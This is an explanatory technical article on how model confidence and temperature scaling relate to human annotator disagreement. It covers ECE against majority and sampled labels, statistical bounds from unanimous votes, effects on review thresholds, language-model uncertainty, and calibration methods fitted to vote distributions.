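In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object that researchers use the two words for too many different quantities. "Aleatoric", for example, has meant the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data and a term computed from the model's predictions. The estimates also overlap in practice. *Position* (2025) cites experiments in which estimates of epistemic uncertainty predicted annotator noise about as well as aleatoric estimates did.

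These criticisms make it risky to trust a model's own division of its uncertainty. They matter less for clear items, because repeated labels show directly whether labels vary within each item or only between items, whatever the two quantities are called.

### Why a perfect copy of the votes fails the usual test

If the probabilities should describe people, ECE against majority labels is the wrong measure. Baan and colleagues made this argument in 2022 with an imaginary classifier that they call an oracle:

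1. A classifier that predicts the true vote shares for every item should count as perfectly calibrated.
2. The oracle does this by looking up the votes.
3. Its top class is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 1.
4. Its confidence is the share of people who chose that label, which is below 1 whenever anyone dissented.
5. Its confidence is therefore below its accuracy on every contested item, and its ECE is 1 minus its average confidence.

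On the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, the oracle's ECE is 0.25, so the majority label received about 75% of the votes on average. The real network that Baan and colleagues tested got 26% of the pairs wrong, yet its ECE was only 0.14 before scaling. The oracle also scored worse on a version of ECE that checks every class separately, at 0.16 against 0.10. To reach an ECE of zero, the oracle would have to give the majority label a probability of 100% even on pairs where people split almost evenly three ways. Baan and colleagues conclude that calibration should compare predictions with the votes item by item.

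Tao and colleagues accept the criticism of majority labels but keep ECE, computing it against sampled labels instead. The oracle is calibrated by this measure, because its predictions with a confidence of 0.6 match a random annotator's label 60% of the time. Tao and colleagues argue that the measure also has practical meaning, because it captures the overconfidence a user would experience when drawing one person's label.

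That answers the objection about the oracle, but ECE against sampled labels still averages over groups of items. Suppose a classifier picks the majority label on every SNLI pair in ChaosNLI, always with a confidence of 0.75. Its ECE against sampled labels is about zero, although its confidence is 25 points too low on the unanimous marathon pair and about 41 points too high on the evenly split one.

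Neither side of this debate refutes the argument that 0.92 is a fair confidence on clear items. When everyone agrees on an item, a sampled label is always the majority label, so the two versions of ECE give the same result. The classifier that assigns 0.92 confidence to 100 such photographs and is right on 92 of them is therefore calibrated under both.

### How far agreement can serve as a standard

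All these comparisons treat a unanimous vote as proof that an item is clear, but a small number of votes proves little. If a share $d$ of the population would dissent, the chance that none of $n$ randomly chosen annotators does is $(1-d)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the dissenting share:

$$d = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Unanimous votes | Upper bound on dissent | Where this number of votes occurs |
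|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | original SNLI and MNLI labels |
| 10 | 26% | FER+, at most |
| 51 | 5.7% | CIFAR-10H, on average |
| 100 | 3.0% | ChaosNLI |

A confidence of 0.92 leaves 8% for other classes. If we read that 8% as the share of people who would choose another class, it is inconsistent with a hundred unanimous votes and narrowly inconsistent with 51, but consistent with ten. Read the same way, even a confidence of 0.6 is consistent with five unanimous votes.

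The bound assumes that the annotators vote independently and that someone chose the item before seeing its votes. Selecting the unanimous items from a large dataset will include some that are unanimous only because people who would have disagreed happened not to vote on them. Collecting new votes on the selected items would avoid this problem.

Unanimous annotators can also be wrong. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), which combines a review of 132 publications with ten interviews, separates reliability, or whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, or whether it is correct. Annotators can agree because they share a flawed assumption or misread unclear instructions in the same way. If all 51 people mistake a blurred deer for a horse, a confidence of 1 in "horse" matches the votes but is wrong about the animal. The model's doubt about such an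 item could be justified even though no vote supports it.

Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Harvey and colleagues trace annotation problems to error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. Only some of these make more than one class defensible.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate mistakes from valid differences. Four annotators labelled 500 MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reasons for it. By this standard, 188 of the 500 pairs (37.6%) had at least one error. Removing the errors lowered the average number of different labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the disagreement remained.

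One pair shows how annotation errors can make an item look ambiguous. Its first sentence says a newspaper's price could be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and its second says the price can be as much as $5. The annotators initially used all three labels. The two who had chosen entailment and contradiction later rejected their own reasons, leaving only neutral. But two other annotators accepted the reason for contradiction, so whether the pair is ambiguous depends on who judges the errors. Reading other people's reasons may also have led some annotators to reject defensible labels.

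The mix of causes behind disagreement varies between tasks. In a collection of texts described in *Scaling and Disagreements* (Uma, Almanea and Poesio, 2022), players of an online game marked what each phrase refers to. They gave more than one interpretation for 64.3% of the phrases, but only about 10% were really ambiguous. Carelessness and interface problems caused some of the rest. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), where annotators judged how two pieces of text were connected, inherent ambiguity accounted for 31% of the disagreement and annotation error for 11%. For datasets in which people choose the better of two AI responses, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an estimate that fewer than a quarter of the disagreements are pure error.

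Some disagreements come from differences in values. Uma and colleagues note that whether annotators find a text misogynistic depends partly on their gender and politics. If 60% of annotators are certain that it is and 40% are certain that it isn't, the vote is split even though no annotator is in doubt. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) adds that causes of disagreement can combine, since people from different groups may interpret the same ambiguous sentence in systematically different ways. A text that one group labels unanimously may also divide another group. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that a single human distribution per item is a simplification for this reason.

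### When the added uncertainty is an error

Spread on a clear item is always a mismatch with the votes. To count as an error on both readings, it must also exceed the model's risk of being wrong. For a group of items $G$, let $\bar c_G$ be the model's average confidence and $r_G$ the average share of votes for classes other than the one it predicts. The excess is

$$S(G) = (1 - \bar c_G) - r_G$$

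When the votes are unanimous, $r_G$ is the model's error rate. When a few people dissent, $r_G$ is at least as large as the dissenting share, so a positive $S(G)$ means that the spread exceeds both the disagreement among people and the model's errors. The added uncertainty is spurious in this strict sense if three conditions hold:

1. The items themselves, or the model's scores for them, identify the group without any use of their labels or votes.
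2. Enough people have labelled the items to establish that nearly everyone agrees on them.
3. $S(G)$ is above zero by more than chance would explain, on items that played no part in choosing the group.

The table applies the formula to the photographs and to the two-group example used earlier to explain temperature scaling.

| Group | Average confidence | Votes against the prediction | $S(G)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
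| All 100 photographs | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 60 in daylight | 0.92 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 40 at dusk | 0.92 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| 80 clear items from the two-group example, $T = 2.32$ | 0.969 | 0 | 0.031 |

A confidence of 0.92 is justified for the photographs as a whole, but it is too low for those taken in daylight and too high for those taken at dusk. In the two-group example, the clear items had wider logit gaps, so we can identify them from the model's scores. Their excess uncertainty was only 0.0003 before scaling, so temperature scaling created nearly all of the spurious uncertainty. If both groups had the same logit gaps, the uncertainty on the clear items would be spurious only if something else, such as the lighting, set them apart.

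The formula for unanimous votes also gives the number of correct predictions that the third condition requires. If all 60 predictions are correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 4.9%, so a spread of 8% is too large. If all 80 are correct, the bound is 3.7%, which is too high to rule out a spread of 3.1%. Ruling out 3.1% would take about 96 correct predictions in a row, and showing that a confidence of 0.99 is too low would take 299.

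Measuring the distance from the votes can't replace this test. A network could be perfectly calibrated, report 99% confidence on every unanimous photograph, and be wrong on 1% of them. Its confidence would then differ from the votes by about 2 percentage points on average, which is as large as the gap Tao and colleagues found on nearly unanimous photographs after temperature scaling.

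## Can a model's confidence be used to find ambiguous items?

Many systems treat low confidence as a sign that an input is ambiguous, and respond by referring the input to a person or asking for more information. A system can use confidence to estimate how much people disagree, so that a confidence of 0.6 means about 40% of people would choose another class. Or it can use confidence only to rank items, treating those with the lowest confidence as the most likely to be ambiguous.

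Measuring how ambiguous an item is from a model's confidence requires probabilities that match the votes on that item, which a single temperature rarely achieves. To find the ambiguous items by ranking, the model only needs to be less confident on them than on clear ones. A network that gave every clear item a confidence of 0.99 and every ambiguous item 0.98 would separate the two groups perfectly, even though its probabilities for the ambiguous items would be far from the vote shares.

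A model can also rank items well by how much people disagree on them and still mispredict how the votes split. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) therefore scores predictions both by how well the predicted variance tracks the human variance and by how close the predicted label distribution is to the human one.

### When temperature scaling changes the ranking

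With two classes, the confidence at temperature $T$ is $1/(1+e^{-g/T})$, where $g$ is the gap between the logits. A larger gap gives a higher confidence at every temperature, so scaling never changes the ranking of items. Entropy gives the same ranking, because with two classes it falls as confidence rises.

Any measure that depends only on the ranking therefore stays the same. One is Spearman's rank correlation ($\rho$), which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. Another is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. So with two classes, temperature scaling changes which items fall below a fixed threshold, but it can't make a network's confidence better at separating ambiguous items from clear ones.

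With three or more classes, the ranking can change:

| Logits | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, −10) | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| (4, 2.2, 2.2) | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The item in the top row is the less confident of the two at $T = 1$ and the more confident at $T = 2$. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the general condition. If the top logit leads class $j$ by $g_j$, the confidence is

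$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{-g_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes except the top one. Two items swap places at a temperature where their sums are equal, which is about 1.15 in this example.

At low temperatures, the ranking depends on the lead over the runner-up because the smallest gap contributes most to the sum. At high temperatures, it depends on the average lead over all the other classes. The top-row item leads its runner-up by only 1 but has an average lead of 7.5, while the other item's lead is 1.8 on both measures. When people disagree, they often hesitate between two classes, as in the top row. Raising the temperature gives more weight to classes nobody is considering, so the new ranking isn't necessarily better for finding ambiguous items.

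*PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) shows that temperature scaling can change how label probabilities rank across inputs. In its example, one input has probabilities of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and another has (3/4, 1/4, 0). The 1/4 starts below the 1/3s, but extreme flattening raises it to 1/2 and leaves the 1/3s unchanged.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) correctly states that temperature scaling never changes the chosen answer, but is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of confidence values only when there are two options. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) write in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that scaling preserves this ranking and so leaves AUROC unchanged, but their questions have four options, so neither claim is guaranteed. Rabanser and Papernot derive this condition but elsewhere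 describe temperature scaling as a monotone calibration that doesn't improve the ranking.

Temperature scaling usually changes the ranking only slightly. Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100 and measured how far each network's ranking was from one that puts every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one. Temperature scaling improved ECE for all three but left this distance largely unchanged. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) chooses $T$ for the best ranking instead of the best calibration. It also notes that temperature doesn't affect a ranking by the largest logit or by its lead over the second-largest.

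### Eight vision models compared with human votes

A ranking that separates correct predictions from wrong ones may still be poor at finding ambiguous items. Singh and Pakrashi tested this with eight image classifiers (three ResNets, three EfficientNets and two MobileNets). They fine-tuned pretrained networks on one label per image, using majority votes for FER+ and the original single labels for CIFAR-10. They did not apply temperature scaling.

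They then compared each model's confidence and entropy with the entropy of the human votes. The absolute rank correlations were between 0.24 and 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and between 0.41 and 0.55 on FER+. Confidence and entropy gave nearly the same results. Averaging the entropy over all eight models gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.57, slightly higher than the best single model's.

Singh and Pakrashi also checked whether the models disagreed with each other on the images that divided people. The table gives the number of images on which all eight models predicted the same class.

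| Dataset and human votes | All eight models agree | Models divide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, people unanimous | 3,310 | 255 | 3,565 |
| CIFAR-10H, people divided | 5,044 | 1,391 | 6,435 |
| FER+, people unanimous | 815 | 186 | 1,001 |
| FER+, people divided | 1,195 | 1,376 | 2,571 |

On CIFAR-10H, the models disagreed on 22% of the images that people disagreed on and on 7% of the images that people labeled unanimously. On FER+, the figures were 54% and 19%. Disagreement between models is therefore evidence of disagreement between people, but it misses nearly four fifths of the images that people disagreed on in CIFAR-10H and almost half of those in FER+. Temperature scaling wouldn't change any number in this table, because it never changes a model's top class.

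The count of 5,044 photographs in the second row overstates the problem, because a single stray click breaks unanimity. Most of the divided photographs reportedly have a vote entropy well below the average of 0.075, on a scale from 0 to 1. One dissenter among 51 gives an entropy of 0.042, and two who choose the same class give 0.072. Most of the divided photographs therefore probably have a single dissenter and count as clear.

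Stray votes also keep the rank correlation below 1, even for a perfect model, because no model could predict which clear photographs will get a careless click. This effect probably explains part of the difference between the datasets, since disagreement about faces is more common and more substantial.

Most of the models chose the wrong class on only 8 of the 5,044 photographs where the models agreed and people didn't. Their confidence that they would match the label was justified, but it didn't show that some people would have chosen another class. The FER+ result is more worrying, because most of the models were wrong on 103 of the 1,195 faces.

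### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose a system sends an item to a person for review whenever the model's confidence is below 0.95. With two classes, this happens when the logit gap is less than $T \ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about $2.94\,T$. Doubling the temperature therefore doubles the gap needed to avoid review.

Consider 1,000 items, of which 900 are clear and 100 are ambiguous. Ambiguous items tend to have smaller gaps, but the two groups overlap.

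| Logit gap | Clear items | Ambiguous items | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 250 | 40 | 0.993 | 0.924 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 0.881 | 0.731 |

If the network makes 3 mistakes in the top row, 20 in the middle row and 37 in the bottom row, the usual fit gives a $T$ of about 2. The next table shows what the system sends for review before and after scaling.

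| Rule | Items sent | Ambiguous items found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence below 0.95, $T = 1$ | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Confidence below 0.95, $T = 2$ | 390 | 90 | 300 |
| Confidence below 0.81, $T = 2$ | 100 | 50 | 50 |

After scaling, the system finds 40 more ambiguous items but also gives 250 more false alarms. The share of alarms that are false rises from 50% to 77% because clear items outnumber ambiguous ones nine to one, so even a modest loss of confidence on clear items produces many false alarms.

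Scaling doesn't change how well the network tells the two groups apart. After scaling, lowering the threshold to 0.81 restores the original result. Without scaling, raising it to 0.995 sends the same 390 items. An entropy threshold behaves the same way. With two classes, a confidence of 0.95 corresponds to an entropy of about 0.2 nats, and a threshold at that value sends 100 items before scaling and 390 after. A temperature below 1 has the opposite effect. At $T = 0.62$, the confidence of the items in the bottom row of the first table rises to 0.96, and the system sends nothing.

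With more classes, the extra alarms can also depend on which labels the engineer used to fit $T$. In the earlier ten-class example, the clear photograph has confidence 0.829 at the temperature fitted to votes and 0.976 at the one fitted to majority labels, so a rule that flags items below 0.95 for review would flag it only at the first temperature.

How many alarms are false also depends on how common ambiguity is. If a share $a$ of the items is ambiguous, and the system flags a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of the clear ones, the share of alarms that are correct is

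$$\frac{a\,d}{a\,d + (1-a)\,f}$$

When Singh and Pakrashi's models divided on a photograph, people had also divided on it 85% of the time. That figure is high partly because people divided on 64% of all the photographs. The models divided on 22% of these ambiguous photographs and 7% of the rest. If those rates stayed the same but only 10% of the photographs were ambiguous, people would have divided on only about a quarter of the photographs that the models divided on.

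Singh and Pakrashi also tried a threshold of 0.95 on the average confidence of their unscaled models. With this threshold, 84.0% of the photographs and 49.1% of the faces were decided automatically. Human entropy averaged 0.057 for those photographs and 0.156 for those faces. Given the whole-dataset averages of 0.075 and 0.247, it must have averaged about 0.17 and 0.33 for the images below the threshold. The threshold therefore separates more contested images from less contested ones, but imperfectly.

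They conclude that the images people found ambiguous mostly end up above the threshold. This fits the photographs, where images above the threshold account for about 64% of the total human entropy. For faces, the share is only about 31%, so most of the disagreement is on images below the threshold, which a person would review.

### Abstaining, reviewing, annotating and asking

An abstaining system declines to answer when its confidence is too low. Researchers usually judge such systems by their accuracy on the items they do answer, which gives little reward for detecting ambiguity. If a classifier picks the majority label for a photograph that splits people 60 to 40, abstaining would lower its score. An engineer who wants the system to abstain on such photographs has to score it against people's votes.

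Kumaran and colleagues show that language models use something like an internal confidence threshold. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an extra option to abstain. Lower confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. They also shifted the internal activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, and found that it abstained less often when shifted towards a pattern associated with high confidence and more often when shifted towards one associated with low confidence. However, all the questions had a correct answer, so the experiment concerns gaps in knowledge rather than ambiguity.

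A human reviewer can't tell from low confidence whether an item is ambiguous or just hard for the model. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) proposes using entropy to flag items for review, after finding that models were less certain about a statement that could be read as causal or not. It also found confident errors, which an entropy flag would miss. For example, a small model misread the word "bug" in a software context. The paper leaves the comparison with human judgments of difficulty to future work.

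*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between language models from different companies instead of a single model's confidence. It directs experts to the labels on which the models disagree most so they can revise the instructions for annotators. The paper notes that the disagreement score doesn't show whether a label or a prediction is wrong. False alarms matter less here than when filtering individual items, because the experts are looking for unclear instructions and can draw on many examples.

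In active learning, a model helps to choose which items people should label next, often those on which its confidence is low. But low confidence doesn't show how many labels an item needs. One label is often enough for a clear item that the model has trouble classifying, while an ambiguous item needs many to show how people's answers are split. With two classes, temperature scaling makes no difference to a system that always picks the 100 items with the lowest confidence. But a system that picks every item below a confidence threshold will request more labels for clear items after the temperature goes up.

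In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) chose items for annotation using a network with a separate output for each annotator. Selecting items by the entropy of the network's predictions for the annotators as a group worked well on both datasets, and matched the performance of training on all the annotations while saving up to 70% of the labelling budget. The network had learned from individual annotators' labels, so the result doesn't show that confidence learned from majority labels would work as well.

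Selection can also distort how much disagreement a dataset seems to contain. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) compared the entropy of the selected labels with that of all available labels for the same items. With two of the selection strategies, the selected labels eventually became more divided than the full set. A classifier trained or calibrated on them would overestimate how much people disagree.

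A conversational system can ask the user what they meant instead of guessing. *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time* (2024) studied this in CoDraw, a game in which one player describes a picture and the other tries to reproduce it. The model's uncertainty correlated poorly with people's decisions to ask for clarification. The researchers suggest this may be because people differ widely in when they ask. Their system asks whenever its uncertainty passes a threshold, which they adjust to control the number of questions. If an engineer raised the temperature of such a system without changing the threshold, it would ask more questions about requests that were already clear.

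Language models can also give varied answers to a clear question, or the same answer to an ambiguous one. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which doesn't name the sport. A model that always treats this as a question about football will give the same answer every time, while a clear question about an obscure fact can produce a different guess on each attempt. The paper proposes measuring the spread over possible interpretations of the question instead of the spread over answers, and reports that this detects ambiguity better.

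### Language models and human disagreement

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a logit for every possible next token. There are two common ways to get a distribution over labels from the model. One is to read off the probabilities of the tokens that stand for the labels. The other is to ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each label.

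Two temperatures are involved. The *sampling temperature*, which the user or developer sets in advance, divides the logits before the model draws its next token, so it affects what the model writes. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token. The *fitted* $T$ of temperature scaling changes only the reported probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, sampled one model's answers at a temperature of 0.7 and separately fitted a $T$ on 1,000 other questions.

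Early results were poor. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023) tested both ways of obtaining a distribution on ChaosNLI, with models such as GPT-3 and Flan-T5. On the SNLI pairs and the short stories, none came closer to the votes than a version of RoBERTa trained for the task. On the 100 most contested items, accuracy dropped sharply and nearly every model's predictions were further from the votes. Stable Vicuna came closest on these items, but it was one of the least accurate models on the full dataset, and Lee and colleagues attribute its result to coincidence.

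In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) tested ranking directly. They trained 24 small BERT-type models and several larger ones of about a billion parameters each to classify sentence pairs, then compared the models' average entropy with the entropy of the votes in ChaosNLI.

| Models | Rank correlation, SNLI pairs | Rank correlation, MNLI pairs |
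|---|---|---|
| Small BERT-type models | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| Models with about a billion parameters | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Mickus and colleagues also tried conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. Set size did no better than entropy on the SNLI pairs and at best slightly better on the MNLI pairs.

Mickus and colleagues trace part of the problem to confident mistakes. Entropy was low both on pairs that nearly all the models classified correctly and on pairs that nearly all of them got wrong. The models also made more mistakes on pairs that people disagreed on, so some of these pairs were among those with the lowest entropy. They did not tune each model separately, and they expect that more accurate models would have higher correlations.

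Newer models still predict human disagreement about emotion labels poorly. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to label 2,000 Reddit comments with any of 28 categories. They collected 40 responses per comment from each model, ten at each of four sampling temperatures. The rank correlation between the entropy of the responses and the entropy of the human labels was 0.20 to 0.24. A much smaller RoBERTa model trained on the same kind of comments reached 0.47.

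Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 increased Qwen's correlation from 0.11 to 0.21 but left GPT's at about 0.21. Even at temperature 0, the responses had some entropy, largely because the prompt allowed several emotions in one response. Entropy therefore reflects both uncertainty about which emotion applies and predictions that a comment expresses more than one.

In a separate test, Inoshita and colleagues fitted $T$ to bring the distribution of responses closer to the human one. This reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two by only 1% to 4%. The human distribution is also noisy, because each comment had only three to five annotators.

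Repeated answers can also be too consistent to reveal ambiguity. *AMEL* (2026) asked language models each yes-or-no question ten times and measured the entropy of the answers. The models were confident on 79% of the items that the author had coded as ambiguous. This is weaker evidence than the comparisons with ChaosNLI because it relies on one person's judgment of ambiguity instead of a set of votes. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that other recent work found that models partly match human disagreement, to a degree that varies by model.

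*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It compared several measures based on the models' answer probabilities with the entropy of human answers to multiple-choice questions. The correlations were mostly weak to moderate and showed no consistent relationship with model size. They were clearest on general-knowledge questions, which people answer differently mainly because some don't know the answer. On opinion questions, where more than one answer is defensible, the correlations appeared consistently but were very weak.

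Training models to follow instructions tended to make them match human uncertainty less well, and it also worsened their calibration on many measures.

The models' internal activations contained more information about human disagreement than their output probabilities did. For Gemma 2 9B, the best correlation with human disagreement was 0.32 for measures based on the output and about 0.6 for a linear formula applied to the activations. The activations had an advantage in this comparison, because Moore and colleagues fitted the formula to human answers and used the output measures as they were. But they tested the formula on questions left out of the fitting, so the activations do contain information about human disagreement that the output measures only partly capture.

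## Which methods can keep clear items certain and ambiguous items uncertain?

A formula that only rescales a network's logits can't distinguish a clear item from an ambiguous one if both have the same logits. A method that uses the photograph or sentence itself can draw on information missing from the logits, and retraining the network can change the logits. The table sorts the main remedies by what they change.

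| What the method changes | Example | Can two items with the same original logits get different probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature, computed from the logits | Per-item temperature | No |
| The temperature, computed from the input | Item-level scaling learned in training | Yes |
| The formula applied to the logits | Dirichlet calibration fitted to votes | No |
| The training labels, using votes | Training on human label distributions | Yes |
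| The training labels, without votes | Label smoothing | Yes, but the labels don't mark which items are ambiguous |
| The training inputs and labels | Mixup | Yes, but the labels don't mark which items are ambiguous |

### A separate temperature for each item

A per-item method replaces the single $T$ with a small formula that computes a temperature for every input. Tao and colleagues tested a formula with four features: the largest logit, the entropy of the prediction, the gap between the two highest probabilities, and the confidence. With $\phi(z_i)$ for the four features of item $i$, the temperature is

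$$T_i = \ln\bigl(1 + e^{\,w \cdot \phi(z_i) + b}\bigr) + 0.1$$

The logarithm keeps the temperature positive. The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ minimise NLL against majority labels, the same objective as in ordinary temperature scaling.

Such a formula could work well in the earlier two-group example, where clear items have a logit gap of 8 and ambiguous ones a gap of 4. It could sharpen the predictions on clear items and give the ambiguous ones a temperature near 9.9. But fitting would produce this result only because 8 of the 20 ambiguous predictions don't match their labels. If the network picked the majority class on every ambiguous item, all 20 predictions would match, and fitting would sharpen them too.

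In practice, the per-item temperatures gave a slightly higher ECE against sampled labels than a single temperature in all eight combinations of network and dataset, by 0.06 to 1.46 percentage points. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, for example, ECE was 4.40% with per-item temperatures and 4.29% with one $T$. Tao and colleagues explain that the formula depends on the model's uncertainty, which is only loosely related to disagreement among people. However, the average NLL against the votes was slightly lower with per-item temperatures in five of the eight cases. Tao and colleagues didn't fit the formula to votes, so we don't know how well it would do with better labels.

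Uma and colleagues computed the scaling from the input itself and learned it while training the classifier on human label distributions. Their formula is similar, but it uses the input's features $x_i$ instead of the logits:

$$T_i = \ln\bigl(1 + e^{\,W x_i + b}\bigr)$$

This method multiplies each item's logits by its own $T_i$ instead of dividing by it, so a *low* $T_i$ flattens the prediction. Two photographs with the same logits can therefore get different probabilities, for example because one is blurred.

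They compared training with and without this scaling on five datasets. The loss in the table is the cross-entropy between the human label distribution and the prediction, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Main source of disagreement | Accuracy, without → with scaling | Loss, without → with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe (outdoor photographs) | Overlapping classes | 85.0% → 86.3% | 1.671 → 1.656 |
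| Word classes in tweets | Ambiguous language | 80.0% → 80.0% | 1.268 → 1.547 |
| Phrases that mention something new or old | Ambiguity and carelessness | 93.0% → 93.0% | 0.467 → 0.395 |
| CIFAR-10H | Blurred images | 66.6% → 63.9% | 1.109 → 1.223 |
| ArMIS (misogyny in Arabic tweets) | Annotators' political views | 77.8% → 76.8% | 0.586 → 0.636 |

Item-level scaling clearly raised accuracy only on LabelMe, where a photograph can show both a "tall building" and the "inside city". There, the learned scaling correlated with annotator agreement at about 0.3. It flattened predictions most for three classes that people often confuse, so part of what it learned was probably about classes rather than individual photographs.

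Scaling made predictions worse on ArMIS, where three annotators with liberal, moderate and conservative views labelled every tweet. Uma and colleagues suggest that scaling suits random disagreement but not disagreement caused by annotators' biases. The five datasets also differ in size and task, so they can't establish this. ArMIS had only 674 training tweets, so overfitting could explain the result.

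The CIFAR-10H result is the most worrying for clear items, because people agree on most of those photographs and the extra factor made both accuracy and fit worse. A flexible network can already learn smaller logit gaps for ambiguous inputs without that factor, so adding it mostly changes how training proceeds.

### Richer formulas fitted to votes

Dirichlet calibration can use the pattern of logits across classes. Tao and colleagues fitted a version of it to votes. Theirs starts from the logits, which makes it the same calculation as matrix scaling:

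$$q_i = \text{softmax}(W z_i + b)$$

They chose the $K \times K$ weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise the average KL divergence from the votes to $q_i$, plus a penalty that discourages overfitting. With ten classes, $W$ and $b$ contain 110 numbers to fit.

Suppose a three-class network gives a cat photograph logits of 6 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for ship, and gives a ship photograph logits of 0, 2 and 6 in the same order. Both predictions have a confidence of 0.98, so a single temperature changes both confidences equally. If people often hesitate between cats and dogs, a method that combines logits across classes can learn to add half of the cat logit to the dog logit. The cat photograph's logits become 6, 5 and 0, and its confidence falls to 0.73, while the ship photograph stays at 0.98. But confidence also falls to 0.73 for a photograph of an unmistakable cat if its original logits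 are 6, 2 and 0.

| Network and dataset | ECE: one $T$, votes | ECE: Dirichlet, majority labels | ECE: Dirichlet, votes | NLL: one $T$, votes | NLL: Dirichlet, majority labels | NLL: Dirichlet, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10H | 1.51% | 4.46% | 1.25% | 0.293 | 0.395 | 0.271 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10H | 0.85% | 4.70% | 0.72% | 0.278 | 0.394 | 0.255 |
| RoBERTa, ChaosNLI | 3.22% | 11.55% | 2.57% | 0.862 | 0.889 | 0.839 |
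| DeBERTa, ChaosNLI | 3.45% | 12.69% | 3.19% | 0.877 | 0.895 | 0.836 |

The ECE values use sampled labels and the NLL values use votes. Dirichlet calibration fitted to votes did best in every row, but most of its advantage over ordinary temperature scaling came from using votes. For ResNet-50, fitting a single temperature to votes lowered ECE by 2.8 points, and switching to Dirichlet calibration lowered it by only another 0.26 points.

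These averages don't show whether clear items stayed certain, and Tao and colleagues broke errors down by disagreement only for methods fitted to majority labels. ECE can also be misleading here. Isotonic regression fitted to votes had the lowest ECE of any method for ResNet-50, at 0.72%, but its Brier score of 0.115 was worse than the 0.112 from ordinary temperature scaling.

### Why one vote per item is nearly enough

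One vote per item can be enough to fit the temperature, and the earlier CIFAR-10H result is not the only evidence for this. In all eight combinations that Tao and colleagues tested, fitting to one vote per item gave an ECE within 0.6 percentage points of the ECE from fitting to all the votes.

The reason is that the loss on a random vote has the right average. If a share $h_k$ of people choose class $k$, the expected loss on one random annotator's label $y$ is

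$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln p_y] = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k \ln p_k$$

The right side is the loss against the full vote distribution. A single vote can be far from its item's distribution, but these deviations largely cancel over thousands of items, and the fit estimates only one number. The richer formulas estimate more numbers, and on CIFAR-10H they needed a handful of votes per photograph to come close to their best ECE.

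The vote has to come from a random annotator, not from a majority vote or an expert's correction. If an organisation has each item labelled once by whichever worker is free, ordinary temperature scaling on those labels already fits the temperature to such votes. But with one vote per item, we can estimate only how much people disagree overall, not which items they disagree about. The fitted temperature therefore flattens the predictions for clear items as much as a temperature fitted to the full vote distributions would.

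### Training the network on votes

One can train the network to predict people's votes instead of adjusting it after training. The loss then compares the prediction with the human label distribution rather than with a single correct class, so the network can learn which input features go with disagreement. If people disagree about blurred images of animals and agree about sharp ones, training can produce different logits for the two kinds of image.

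Peterson and colleagues introduced this use of CIFAR-10H. They continued training several networks on different kinds of labels and measured the loss against human votes. Across three networks, the results were:

| Labels used in further training | Loss against human votes |
|---|---|
| Original single labels | 0.42 to 0.51 |
| Original single labels, with Mixup | 0.40 to 0.49 |
| Average votes for each class | 0.36 to 0.37 |
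| Votes for each image | 0.27 to 0.29 |
| One sampled vote at a time | 0.28 |

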